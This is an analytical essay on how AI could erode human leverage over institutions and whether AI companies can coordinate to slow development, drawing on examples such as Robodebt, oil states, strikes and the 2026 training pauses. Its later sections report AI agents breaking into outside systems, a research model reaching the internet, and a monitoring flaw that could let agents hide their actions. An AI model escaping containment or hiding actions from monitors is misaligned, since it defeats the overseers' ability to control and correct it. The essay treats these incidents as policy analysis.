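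Replacing a supplier also doesn't restore human work. A bank that switches from one company's AI model to another's has made the first company compete for its business, but the bank still has no loan officers, and its former staff have not regained their bargaining power. If both models wrongly reject the same applicants, switching won't correct the error either. The sceptic's argument is therefore a strong answer to concerns about lock-in to one product, but a much weaker answer to concerns about dependence on AI in general.

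### Expiry dates, fallbacks and practice

Collingridge advised preferring technologies that are cheap to correct if they turn out to be wrong. One way to apply this advice is to give an automated system an expiry date, after which it stops unless somebody decides to renew it. In the replacement example, the system would have to expire before 3.75 years. At three years, a replacement costs 44 million and the decision-makers would still choose it, but at five years they would renew the faulty system.

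An expiry date also needs an alternative that is ready to use. The Post Office has extended its Horizon contract past its end dates because its branches could not work without the software. American surveillance law gives some evidence that renewal easily becomes a habit. In 2006, Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 powers in the 2001 Patriot Act that were due to expire. It extended the other two several times but let them lapse in 2020, which shows that expiry dates can still work.

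Automatic expiry can also remove a protection. Australian officials marked the files of some vulnerable people so that Robodebt would exclude them or staff would give them more help. These marks often lapsed and the people became subject to the scheme, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the marks not expire automatically and that staff contact the person before removing one. Expiry dates are therefore safer on powers to take money from people than on safeguards.

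A fallback is another way of doing the work if the system has to stop. Going back to the old way may not be safe either. The Justice Gap reports evidence of faults in Capture, an accounting system that the Post Office used before Horizon. An organisation therefore has to test its fallback, for instance by switching off the automated system for a day and counting how many cases staff decide and how many they get wrong.

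Suppose the owners in the replacement example spend 1 million a year on experienced staff and regular tests, so that the replacement cost rises by 2 million a year instead of 8 million. Lock-in then comes after 15 years. By then they would have spent 15 million, less than the fault's harm over two years.

An organisation may not need to keep many experienced people to be able to replace its software with staff. Suppose an office needs 2,000 clerks to do this, and each experienced clerk can train four new ones a year, who can then train others. The office would have enough clerks during the third year if it started with 50, and during the fourth if it started with only five. An office that kept nobody would first have to find teachers elsewhere, which might be impossible if every other office had automated too. Real trainees may need much longer before they can teach. Robodebt is a milder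 example. When its online system failed, the department took on large numbers of short-term workers to answer enquiries, which takes less training than diagnosing cancer.

The staff who remain also need enough practice. Doctors at the Polish clinics still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, yet their unassisted detection rate fell. If AI caused that fall, that much practice was not enough to prevent it. A hospital that relies on its doctors as a fallback would therefore have to keep measuring how often they find adenomas without the software, and give more training to those whose results decline.

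## Does human labour restrain institutions?

The clerks and doctors an organisation keeps as a fallback can also refuse an order, go on strike or tell a reporter what they have seen. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that dependence on such people may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. Their argument rests on this implicit alignment. Nobody designed it, and it is easy to overlook because every society has had it. If AI did the work instead, this restraint could disappear without any change in the law.

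Labour might restrain institutions through refusal, bargaining and spending. People who carry out orders can refuse or expose them. Workers, taxpayers and soldiers can withhold something an institution needs until it changes course. And wages let people pay for what they want, which gives firms a reason to produce it. AI could weaken these restraints at different times, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

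### Fifty people and an unlawful order

Suppose a minister gives an unlawful order that needs 50 people to carry it out, and each of them refuses with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is

*(1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 36%*

If software takes over the work of 45 of them, the chance rises to 90%, even though the remaining five are as conscientious as before.

This calculation leaves out the minister's power to replace people. Suppose the order needs 50 people, and he has one substitute for each person who refuses. If the substitutes also refuse 2% of the time, the order still goes through about 98% of the time. Exposure is harder to undo than refusal. If each of the 50 had a 2% chance of telling a reporter, there is a 64% chance that at least one would, and dismissing that person would not make the order secret again.

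The sum also leaves out how refusals spread. Suppose that after one person refuses, each person the minister asks has a 20% chance of refusing. If the first refusal comes about halfway through, about six posts remain to be filled, and the chance that six people all agree is only 26%. Refusal therefore works best when people can see one another refuse and the minister cannot easily find others to do the job.

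Christopher Browning's history *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a case with similar numbers. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion told nearly 500 men to round up the Jews of Józefów, a village in Poland, and shoot most of them. He said that older men who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did, or roughly 2.5%. He did not punish them, and the rest killed about 1,500 people that day. Some men asked to stop once the shooting had begun, but too few to end it. The massacre depended on human labour from start to finish, and the men could have refused without danger.

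Soldiers and police have sometimes decided whether a government survived, though. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. In the Philippines in 1986, part of the army turned against President Marcos, and other soldiers would not attack the crowds protecting the rebels. Marcos fled within days. In Burma two years later, the army stayed loyal, shot large numbers of protesters and kept power.

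Stephan and Chenoweth's comparison cannot show how much the defections achieved, because soldiers may also desert a government they expect to fall. Their list covers only sizeable campaigns, so it leaves out protests that the police stopped early. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would make such early suppression more common by helping governments predict unrest and break it up before soldiers face a crowd. Nonviolent campaigns were already becoming less successful before AI could replace soldiers, and Chenoweth has reported that fewer than 34% of those since 2010 succeeded.

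Officials can also use their discretion to keep a harmful practice going. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Governors, school boards and local officials across the South delayed desegregation, closed schools or invented new obstacles. According to Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* (1991), only about 1.2% of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children in 1963–64. The court needed local cooperation to correct an injustice, and the people it relied on held it up for a decade, whereas software that assigned children to schools according to the ruling would have been quicker.

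AI systems might also refuse unlawful orders. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, the AI company Anthropic notes that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate. It wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as some of those others might have done, even if the order comes from Anthropic itself. Such a system would have some advantages over a human official, since nobody could threaten its family or offer it a promotion.

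If one copy of a model accepts an order, the other copies probably will too, so 50 copies do not provide 50 independent judgements. Someone who controls the model can reword the order and try again in private, whereas a minister who approached 100 officers one after another would leave many witnesses. If a model refused 99% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, it would agree at least once in 100 tries about 63% of the time. The owner can also retrain the model or switch to a more obedient one, much as a minister can replace officers, but more easily. Refusal by AI is therefore a good substitute for refusal by people only if nobody who might give the order can secretly change the system that receives it.

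### What people can withhold

Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed things from their people. A state that needed skilled workers built schools, and one that needed a motivated army had reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think something similar happened in South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and both became democracies within about two generations. Even collecting taxes depends largely on people paying without being forced.

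The timing of some voting reforms fits the idea that states grant rights in exchange for military service or taxes. Britain gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1918, at the end of a war that had conscripted millions of them. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam. But India gave every adult the vote in its constitution of 1950, although few Indians paid income tax and its army relied on volunteers. Ideas and popular movements can evidently extend rights without such a bargain.

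An institution can also depend on people's labour without giving them any influence. American plantations could not have run without enslaved workers, who had almost no safe way to withhold their work. One commenter on Davidson's essay observed that even terrible governments have mostly not killed or starved a large fraction of their citizens, and credited this to the governments' need for people. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, were an exception: they relied on forced farm labour, yet about a fifth or more of the population died. Labour restrains rulers only if the rulers understand how much they need it and workers can stop providing it.

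Where workers are free to strike, AI could weaken their position long before it takes most of their jobs. Suppose a firm loses £1 million for each day that all work stops, its staff can afford to strike for 30 days, and their demand would cost the firm £10 million. The firm would lose £30 million by holding out, so it gives in. If software could keep 80% of the work going, the strike would cost only £6 million and the firm would refuse. In general, a strike works if

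*daily loss × days × share of work that software cannot do > cost of the demand*

In this example, the staff lose their leverage once software can do two-thirds of the work, even if the firm still employs all of them. Errors that the staff could once have forced the firm to correct could then persist.

The opposite can happen if the remaining third is essential. When nothing can leave a port without the crane drivers, automating every other job makes a strike by them more costly to the port, because more output depends on each driver. Employers will then look hard for replacements. After most American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the government dismissed more than 11,000 of them and used supervisors and military controllers to keep many flights going. So workers in a few jobs might gain power during automation, at least until machines or other workers can do those jobs.

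### Governments that live on oil

Oil states come closest to showing what happens when a government depends less on its citizens' work and taxes. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether dependence on oil makes a country less democratic. It measured oil dependence by fuel exports as a share of GDP, and democracy on a scale from 0 to 10. It controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of industrialised countries, and how democratic the country had been five years earlier.

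Countries that relied more on oil tended to be less democratic. Oil dependence as high as Angola's, Nigeria's or Kuwait's reduced a country's predicted democracy score by 1.5 points. The effect was larger in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people began exporting $10 billion of oil a year, the model predicted a fall of 0.93 points where the average income was $800, but only 0.16 where it was $8,000.

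Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the theory of implicit alignment, because farming employs far more people than oil does for the same value of exports. But farming also brings less money directly to the government, so the comparison does not show whether jobs or revenue explain the difference.

Ross also found that countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, income and profits were more democratic, and that accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But he counted taxes on company profits together with taxes on wages, so his figures cannot show whether a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would behave like an oil state.

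Ross's main result also relies on comparing countries with oil to those without it, which differ in many other ways that are hard to measure. When he compared each country only with its own past, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its income from resources grew. They did not find this effect, which is known as the resource curse.

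Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, went back to the same data and models. They object that Haber and Menaldo assumed the relationship stayed the same for 200 years. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced effect since about 1980. Foreign companies took much of the income from oil, they argue, until governments in developing countries gained control of it in the 1970s.

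The effect also varies by region. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross's later review of the research, concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

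These studies suggest that oil money has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. They give much less reason to think that it destroys established democracies. Ross saw no discernible harm in Norway, Britain or the United States. The change in the 1970s also suggests that it matters who collects the money. If citizens lost their jobs to AI systems rented from foreign companies, their government might have little to tax, so it could become poorer without becoming more independent of its people.

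### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the comparison to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They note that governments and companies treat people well partly because they benefit from doing so. A state builds schools because educated people produce more, and technology companies in Silicon Valley have offered free meals and laundry because they badly needed programmers. Drago and Laine expect that if AI could do the work more cheaply, the people in charge would invest in AI instead of people.

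Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. An oil state still needs people to run its offices and army, and it has a reason to educate its citizens because the oil may run out. A state with AI and robots that could do every job would not need those workers or have that reason to educate its citizens. Drago and Laine also answer the common argument that some jobs are safe because people will always want a human to do them. Parents may well prefer human teachers, but Drago and Laine think a government that gains nothing from educated citizens will have less reason to pay for schools.

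Their own examples show that the outcome is not inevitable. They quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Each country had its own autocrat, in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010, and most people remained in abject poverty.

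Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers think they face. Oman's government had fought a long rebellion in the province of Dhofar, and generous public services helped to keep the peace. The government hardly needed these people's labour, but it spent money on them because it feared they might rebel. This weakens the claim that rulers look after people only for their economic value. But if AI surveillance and weapons made rebellion hopeless, fear of rebellion would no longer give a government like Oman's a reason to be generous.

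Norway is a better precedent. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, and its people live well. Norway had been a stable democracy with capable, honest officials for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy it, because few start with such good institutions. Their caution implies that countries would do best to strengthen their courts and elections while they still depend on human labour.

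### Who would own the machines?

Davidson's economic reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that people can lose their wages and still have an income. If AI systems earn no wages, everything the economy produces becomes income for the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from cheap new copies should push their pay down to roughly what it costs to run them. Governments could also tax that pay at more than 50% and give the money to people.

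A simple example shows how much depends on the tax. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to the owners of capital. The poorer half of the population earns a quarter of the wages and owns 2.5% of the capital. AI then reduces total wages to 10, and the remaining 90 goes to the owners of capital.

| Income of the poorer half | Wages | Capital | Payments from the state | Total |
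|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 15 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| After automation, no new tax | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 4.75 |
| After automation, with a 30% tax on capital income shared equally | 2.5 | 1.6 | 13.5 | 17.6 |

Without the tax, the economy would have to more than triple before these people were as well off as they used to be. With the tax, they would immediately have a larger share than before, so Davidson is right that there could easily be enough money. But 77% of their income would then come from a payment that the state could stop.

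Income from property would depend on the state too, as Kulveit pointed out in his reply to Davidson. Property rights last only as long as the state enforces them, even in countries like Britain and the United States, where they look secure. Davidson asked how this would differ from today, when wages and savings also depend on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf replied that a pensioner who loses her pension might starve, while a person who loses her savings won't if she can still work.

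The two sides also disagree about whether ordinary people could own enough of the right assets. Kulveit doubts that a broad index fund, which holds small stakes in many companies, would keep up with an economy changing this fast. Davidson expects people to have AI advisers that invest for them. But the commenter who replied on Kulveit's behalf noted that in 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies, however good their advice. Another commenter answered that the same rules would hold back AI investors at least as much. These rules help explain how wealth could concentrate among a few well-placed people, but not how people in general would lose it to machines.

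Kulveit and colleagues also cite an essay by Beren Millidge on England's landed aristocracy, which was rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost much of its influence to entrepreneurs. Its decline is evidence that owning capital does not guarantee power when the economy is changing quickly. But the winners were other people, as Davidson would predict, so the example is weak evidence that humanity as a whole would lose control.

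### Work in 2026

As of October 2026, no country has removed human labour at scale. In 2025, about 72% of people aged 15 to 64 in OECD countries had a job, close to the highest share on record. Catalini and colleagues mention an important exception, young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but they are a small part of the workforce.

A new low in labour's share of income would not by itself show that AI was replacing people. Kulveit and colleagues say the share has been around 60% of American GDP for over a century. A narrower official measure, for American businesses outside farming, fell to just under 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Much of that decline happened between 2000 and the early 2010s, before firms could use anything like today's AI. Economists' explanations include global trade, weaker unions and the growth of a few very large companies,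 any of which could lower the share further.

The central claim of implicit alignment remains untested, because even the most oil-dependent states have needed human soldiers, officials and doctors, and they sell their oil to economies that run on human work. The strike example suggests that employment and wages could stay high for some time after workers have lost much of their power.

### Substitutes for leverage

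Davidson suggests a way to give everyone capital without relying on a new political decision each year. The state would tax AI and give everyone some of the money. People would be legally required to invest it and could spend only the returns. Once they had built up enough, they could live on their own investments.

Alaska has run a similar scheme with its oil money since 1982, though the state owns the fund and pays each resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payment, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend depended on the normal budget process. Residents could still vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised larger payments, but later budgets did not consistently provide them. It would be harder for a government to take money from individual accounts than from a state fund, because each person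 would have a legal claim to her own account, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could still change the law.

Legal rights may be stronger than the pessimists assume. Pensioners cannot strike, yet governments treat them with great care, partly because politicians know that older people vote in large numbers. Since the early 2010s, Britain has generally raised its state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5%. This is probably the best everyday evidence that votes can protect people who have no labour to withhold. The evidence is incomplete because most pensioners once worked, many have working children who would object if the state abandoned them, and the officials who pay them expect to retire one day. Nobody knows whether votes would protect people as well if almost everybody had no labour to withhold.

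Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and using taxes on AI to pay for human participation in important sectors. A country could, for example, require human officers to approve every detention or use of force. It would not need all 50 people in the earlier example, because five who each refused an unlawful order 18% of the time would stop it about as often as 50 who each refused 2% of the time. A few people with secure jobs, legal training and access to the evidence could therefore be a stronger check than many subordinates who are afraid to refuse. They would have to be hard to replace quickly, or the minister could appoint others.

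Someone in such a post who can block an unlawful order can also block a lawful reform, as the desegregation case illustrates. One answer is to let her suspend an order but require her to give reasons, and have a court decide within a fixed time. Lawful reforms would then be delayed by days rather than years. Human approval also slows decisions, which can give others time to object.

Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. The more money or power firms and governments lose by following a rule, the more they will try to get around it, perhaps by keeping a human in the post to approve whatever the software recommends. Broad ownership and legal rights depend on a state that respects them, and requiring humans in certain posts works only if those people have the courage and knowledge to refuse. These safeguards protect against different failures, so a country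 would be safer with all of them than with any one.

### Signs that the restraint is weakening

Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. In 2022 taxes on companies supplied an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, compared with roughly 30% from oil in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun if AI companies came to supply as large a share as Norway's oil. As Norway's record shows, such a share measures exposure rather than harm. Researchers would also have to check whether governments with more AI revenue became slower to answer complaints, spent less on schools or made it harder to vote than similar governments that still relied on taxes on wages.

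Benefits offices could provide evidence much sooner, because they already deal with people who have very different amounts of leverage. Researchers could compare how long an office takes to correct the same kind of error when it affects workers in an essential industry, pensioners, and people who neither work nor usually vote. If pensioners wait no longer than the workers, votes probably provide much of the restraint that Kulveit and colleagues attribute to labour. If both of the other groups wait longer than the workers, labour matters more than Davidson's reply allows for. The researchers would have to choose errors of similar size and difficulty, since complicated cases may also take longer to correct.

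The outcomes of strikes would be a useful early warning. Unions and employers could record how much of the normal work continued during each strike, how much of that work was done by software, and whether the strikers won their demands. If strikes failed more often in firms where software kept the work going, while those firms employed as many people as before, workers would be losing leverage before they lost their jobs.

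## Can people agree to stop or slow down in time?

People who notice a harm, trace its cause and have enough leverage to object may still be unable to stop it if stopping requires rivals to act together. In the production web story, people don't agree on when to slow down until it is too late. Critch and Russell warn that an unchecked AI industry could interfere with its own regulation, as oil companies have with theirs, but much faster.

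In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson thinks it would be fairly easy for Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading laboratories to agree. Governments can regulate companies, and few companies and states lead in AI. He also expects the leaders to deal with one another many times, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Truthful AI could help them negotiate, provided people have solved alignment. That help may come too late, since AI companies slowed down in 2026 largely because they had not solved alignment.

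### Promises that enforce themselves

The game of ten firms was a prisoner's dilemma with ten players: each gains by breaking a deal, but all do better if everyone keeps it. Now suppose that two AI companies choose each month whether to slow down or race, and that a month is worth this much to the company making the choice:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
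| Company races | 5 | 1 |

If they choose only once, both race and get 1 each. If they choose every month, each can promise to slow down and, like the ten firms, threaten to retaliate, in this case by racing for good after a breach. A company that cheats gets 5 until its rival notices, and 1 a month from then on. Cheating does not pay if

*dᵐ ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5*

where *m* is the number of months before the rival responds and *d* is how much the company values next month compared to this one. If *d* is 0.9, the promise holds as long as the rival responds within six months, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. At seven months it fails.

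Patience here also depends on how likely the race is to continue for another month. If a company thinks there is a 30% chance each month that somebody will win outright, *d* is at most 0.7, and the rival has to respond within one month. Davidson's argument is weakest when a company could gain a permanent lead by cheating, because it would never face the punishment and repetition would not restrain it. The promise can also unravel if both companies know which month will be the last, because neither has a reason to keep it that month, and so neither has a reason to keep it the month before.

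Agreement also gets harder as the number of companies grows. Suppose each company breaks the deal, or seems to, in 1% of months, and a single breach ends it for everyone. A deal among three companies then has about a 70% chance of lasting a year, compared with 9% for a deal among 20. When Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view, he imagined about 20 leading companies and at least four competing blocs of countries. More forgiving strategies would help. In the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the winning program cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move, so it could return to cooperation after a breach.

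Even when all these conditions hold, the companies may keep racing, because a company that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. The argument also assumes that each side would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced. If a leader would rather everyone raced, no amount of patience or monitoring will produce a deal.

### Pausing alone

Anthropic began 2026 with a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Critch would expect this, since competition led Anthropic to drop the pledge before it had to act on it.

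Yet both Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, stopped some of their work within months, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reward-based training of its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned training run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | External tests of hacking skills, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
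| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | The first stage of training its next leading model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that after a research model reached the internet in September, OpenAI paused training, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

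OpenAI's rivals kept competing during those 11 days. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. Both companies must have trained these models earlier, so the launches don't show that anyone sped up to exploit the pause. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI later said that the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that the company was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

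Anthropic's delay in November was different because no incident prompted it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company wanted to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment, and was moving more than 100 extra employees to this work. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real sacrifice. But it was a partial one, since smaller research projects continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, and the company had announced two new models on 9 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, which may have made a delay easier to afford.

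Each company paused for its own reasons, not as part of a deal, and set its own conditions for restarting. So the pauses are good evidence that a leading company can withstand stopping for a few weeks, but they do little to show that rivals can agree to stop together.

### Amodei's proposal and the answers to it

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something closer to a deal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees. In 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, includes a more specific list of uses for the time, such as learning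 to read models' internal workings and giving independent auditors plenty of practice.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

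The first step addresses the need for breaches to be visible. Amodei compares it to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

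The evaluators have already proved useful. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, reported in October that a pilot review had found new weaknesses inside OpenAI. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. A rival could hide a breach in the part that evaluators cannot see.

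The second step soon ran into antitrust law, the obstacle Critch had named five years earlier. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) relayed a report on 15 September that leading companies had privately discussed creating a joint safety body. Within a week, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The accusation does not show that there was such an agreement, but it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against one unless the government permits it.

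The American government was unwilling to slow AI down. According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump answered Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who believes this literally would rather race than see both sides slow down, so even a repeated game would not lead them to cooperate. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposed slowdown an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Alberto concluded that the slowdown would not happen.

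On 29 September Trump and six companies instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about internal controls and outside checks. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies met again on 3 December and set deadlines. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January, it is to set minimum standards for internal controls, and "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance. None of these deadlines limits how fast a company may build more capable models. The auditors could still make a later limit easier to enforce if the companies let them see enough.

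The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue talking, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement doesn't commit either country to slow down, but the channel could help them correct problems faster after an accident that crosses borders, as OpenAI and Hugging Face might have done if they had shared information sooner.

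### What the leading companies asked for next

By 30 November both companies wanted rules that would apply to their rivals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. People could relax these limits as safety methods improved, and companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. OpenAI argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

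OpenAI suggested basing the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It promised to publish its own progress on this measure, although rivals might learn something from it. In terms of the repeated game, OpenAI was making its own moves more visible and inviting others to do the same. But the figures would be comparable only if companies tested their models on the same text, and a model can become better at acting in the world without becoming much better at predicting text.

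In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked for legislation, arguing that one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others followed the rules. He proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period he wanted the law to require. Anthropic may be willing to accept only part of the delay on its own, as the prisoner's dilemma would predict, or it may want to test the idea before extending it.

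Amodei has another reason to act first, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Altman's quick promise about evaluators fits this account. This process needs no agreement or threats, but it works best for practices that rivals can adopt without giving up much. As of early December, there was no sign that a rival had matched Anthropic's six-week delay. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence others this way, which also encourages Anthropic to race.

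Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might overtake the democracies. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant countries and companies joined it. If he would, his problem is a prisoner's dilemma, which better monitoring could help to solve. Otherwise, he and the people who want a pause disagree about the goal, and monitoring wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

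### Halting training and withdrawing a system

All of this concerns AI that few people outside the companies were using yet. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) notes that the delay left Anthropic's current models available. No hospital or bank had to learn to work without them. The company bore most of the cost, and its managers could decide on the delay by themselves.

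Stopping the production web would be different because people would have to withdraw systems they already needed. If a model runs on its supplier's computers, shutting it down could be technically simple, since the supplier can cut off every customer at once. But suppose 10,000 organisations rely on a faulty model and 95% of them could manage without it for a month. The other 500 would still have good reason to oppose a shutdown. If they included hospitals and power companies, a government might well decide to keep the model running. The Post Office could not give up Horizon for years after a court had ruled against it, even though it had only its own branches to consider.

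Events in 2026 are therefore mainly a test of whether companies will delay the next model. This matters for course correction because stopping is easiest before societies come to depend on a model. But even if companies had agreed to a long delay, that would not show that societies could withdraw AI systems later.

### Ozone and fossil fuels

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-damaging gases, which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments later tightened the limits, and industrial countries had ended nearly all CFC production by 1996. A few companies made most of the supply, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. These companies could expect to sell the substitutes.

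The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. Members agreed not to buy CFCs from countries outside it, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the switch away from CFCs. Amodei's plan offers China less incentive, since he wants to keep restricting exports to China while seeking its cooperation on safety.

Limiting CFCs was an easier problem than a prisoner's dilemma, at least for the United States. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites an American government estimate that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it nearly $3.6 trillion in benefits. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained almost $1.4 trillion. The treaty's success therefore supports Davidson less than it first appears to, because the most influential country had no temptation to cheat.

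Fossil fuels are much closer to the dilemma. Sunstein cites estimates that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it only $12 billion in benefits. Many economists now expect climate change to do more damage than those estimates assumed, but much of the benefit from one country's cuts still goes to others. The United States never ratified the treaty. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and carbon dioxide emissions from burning them are more than 60% higher than in 1992, when governments adopted the UN climate convention.

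| | CFCs | Fossil fuels | Training the leading AI models | AI systems in daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to stop? | A few chemical companies | Producers and users in nearly every country | A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese | Many suppliers and their customers |
| Is there a substitute? | Yes, within a few years | Partly, but replacing equipment takes decades | Yes, the existing models | Only if staff or another system are ready |
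| Can people see the harm? | Yes, scientists measured a hole in the ozone layer | Slowly, and unevenly around the world | After an incident; otherwise experts dispute it | Often not, if it is gradual |
| Can outsiders check? | Yes, from production records and air samples | Yes, from fuel production and trade | Only with access inside the companies | Only with access to a great many organisations |

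Training the leading models is more like making CFCs in the first two respects, while everyday use of AI is more like burning fossil fuels. That gives people a reason to agree on limits early. The number of companies may also grow as computing gets cheaper and more developers publish models that anyone can download.

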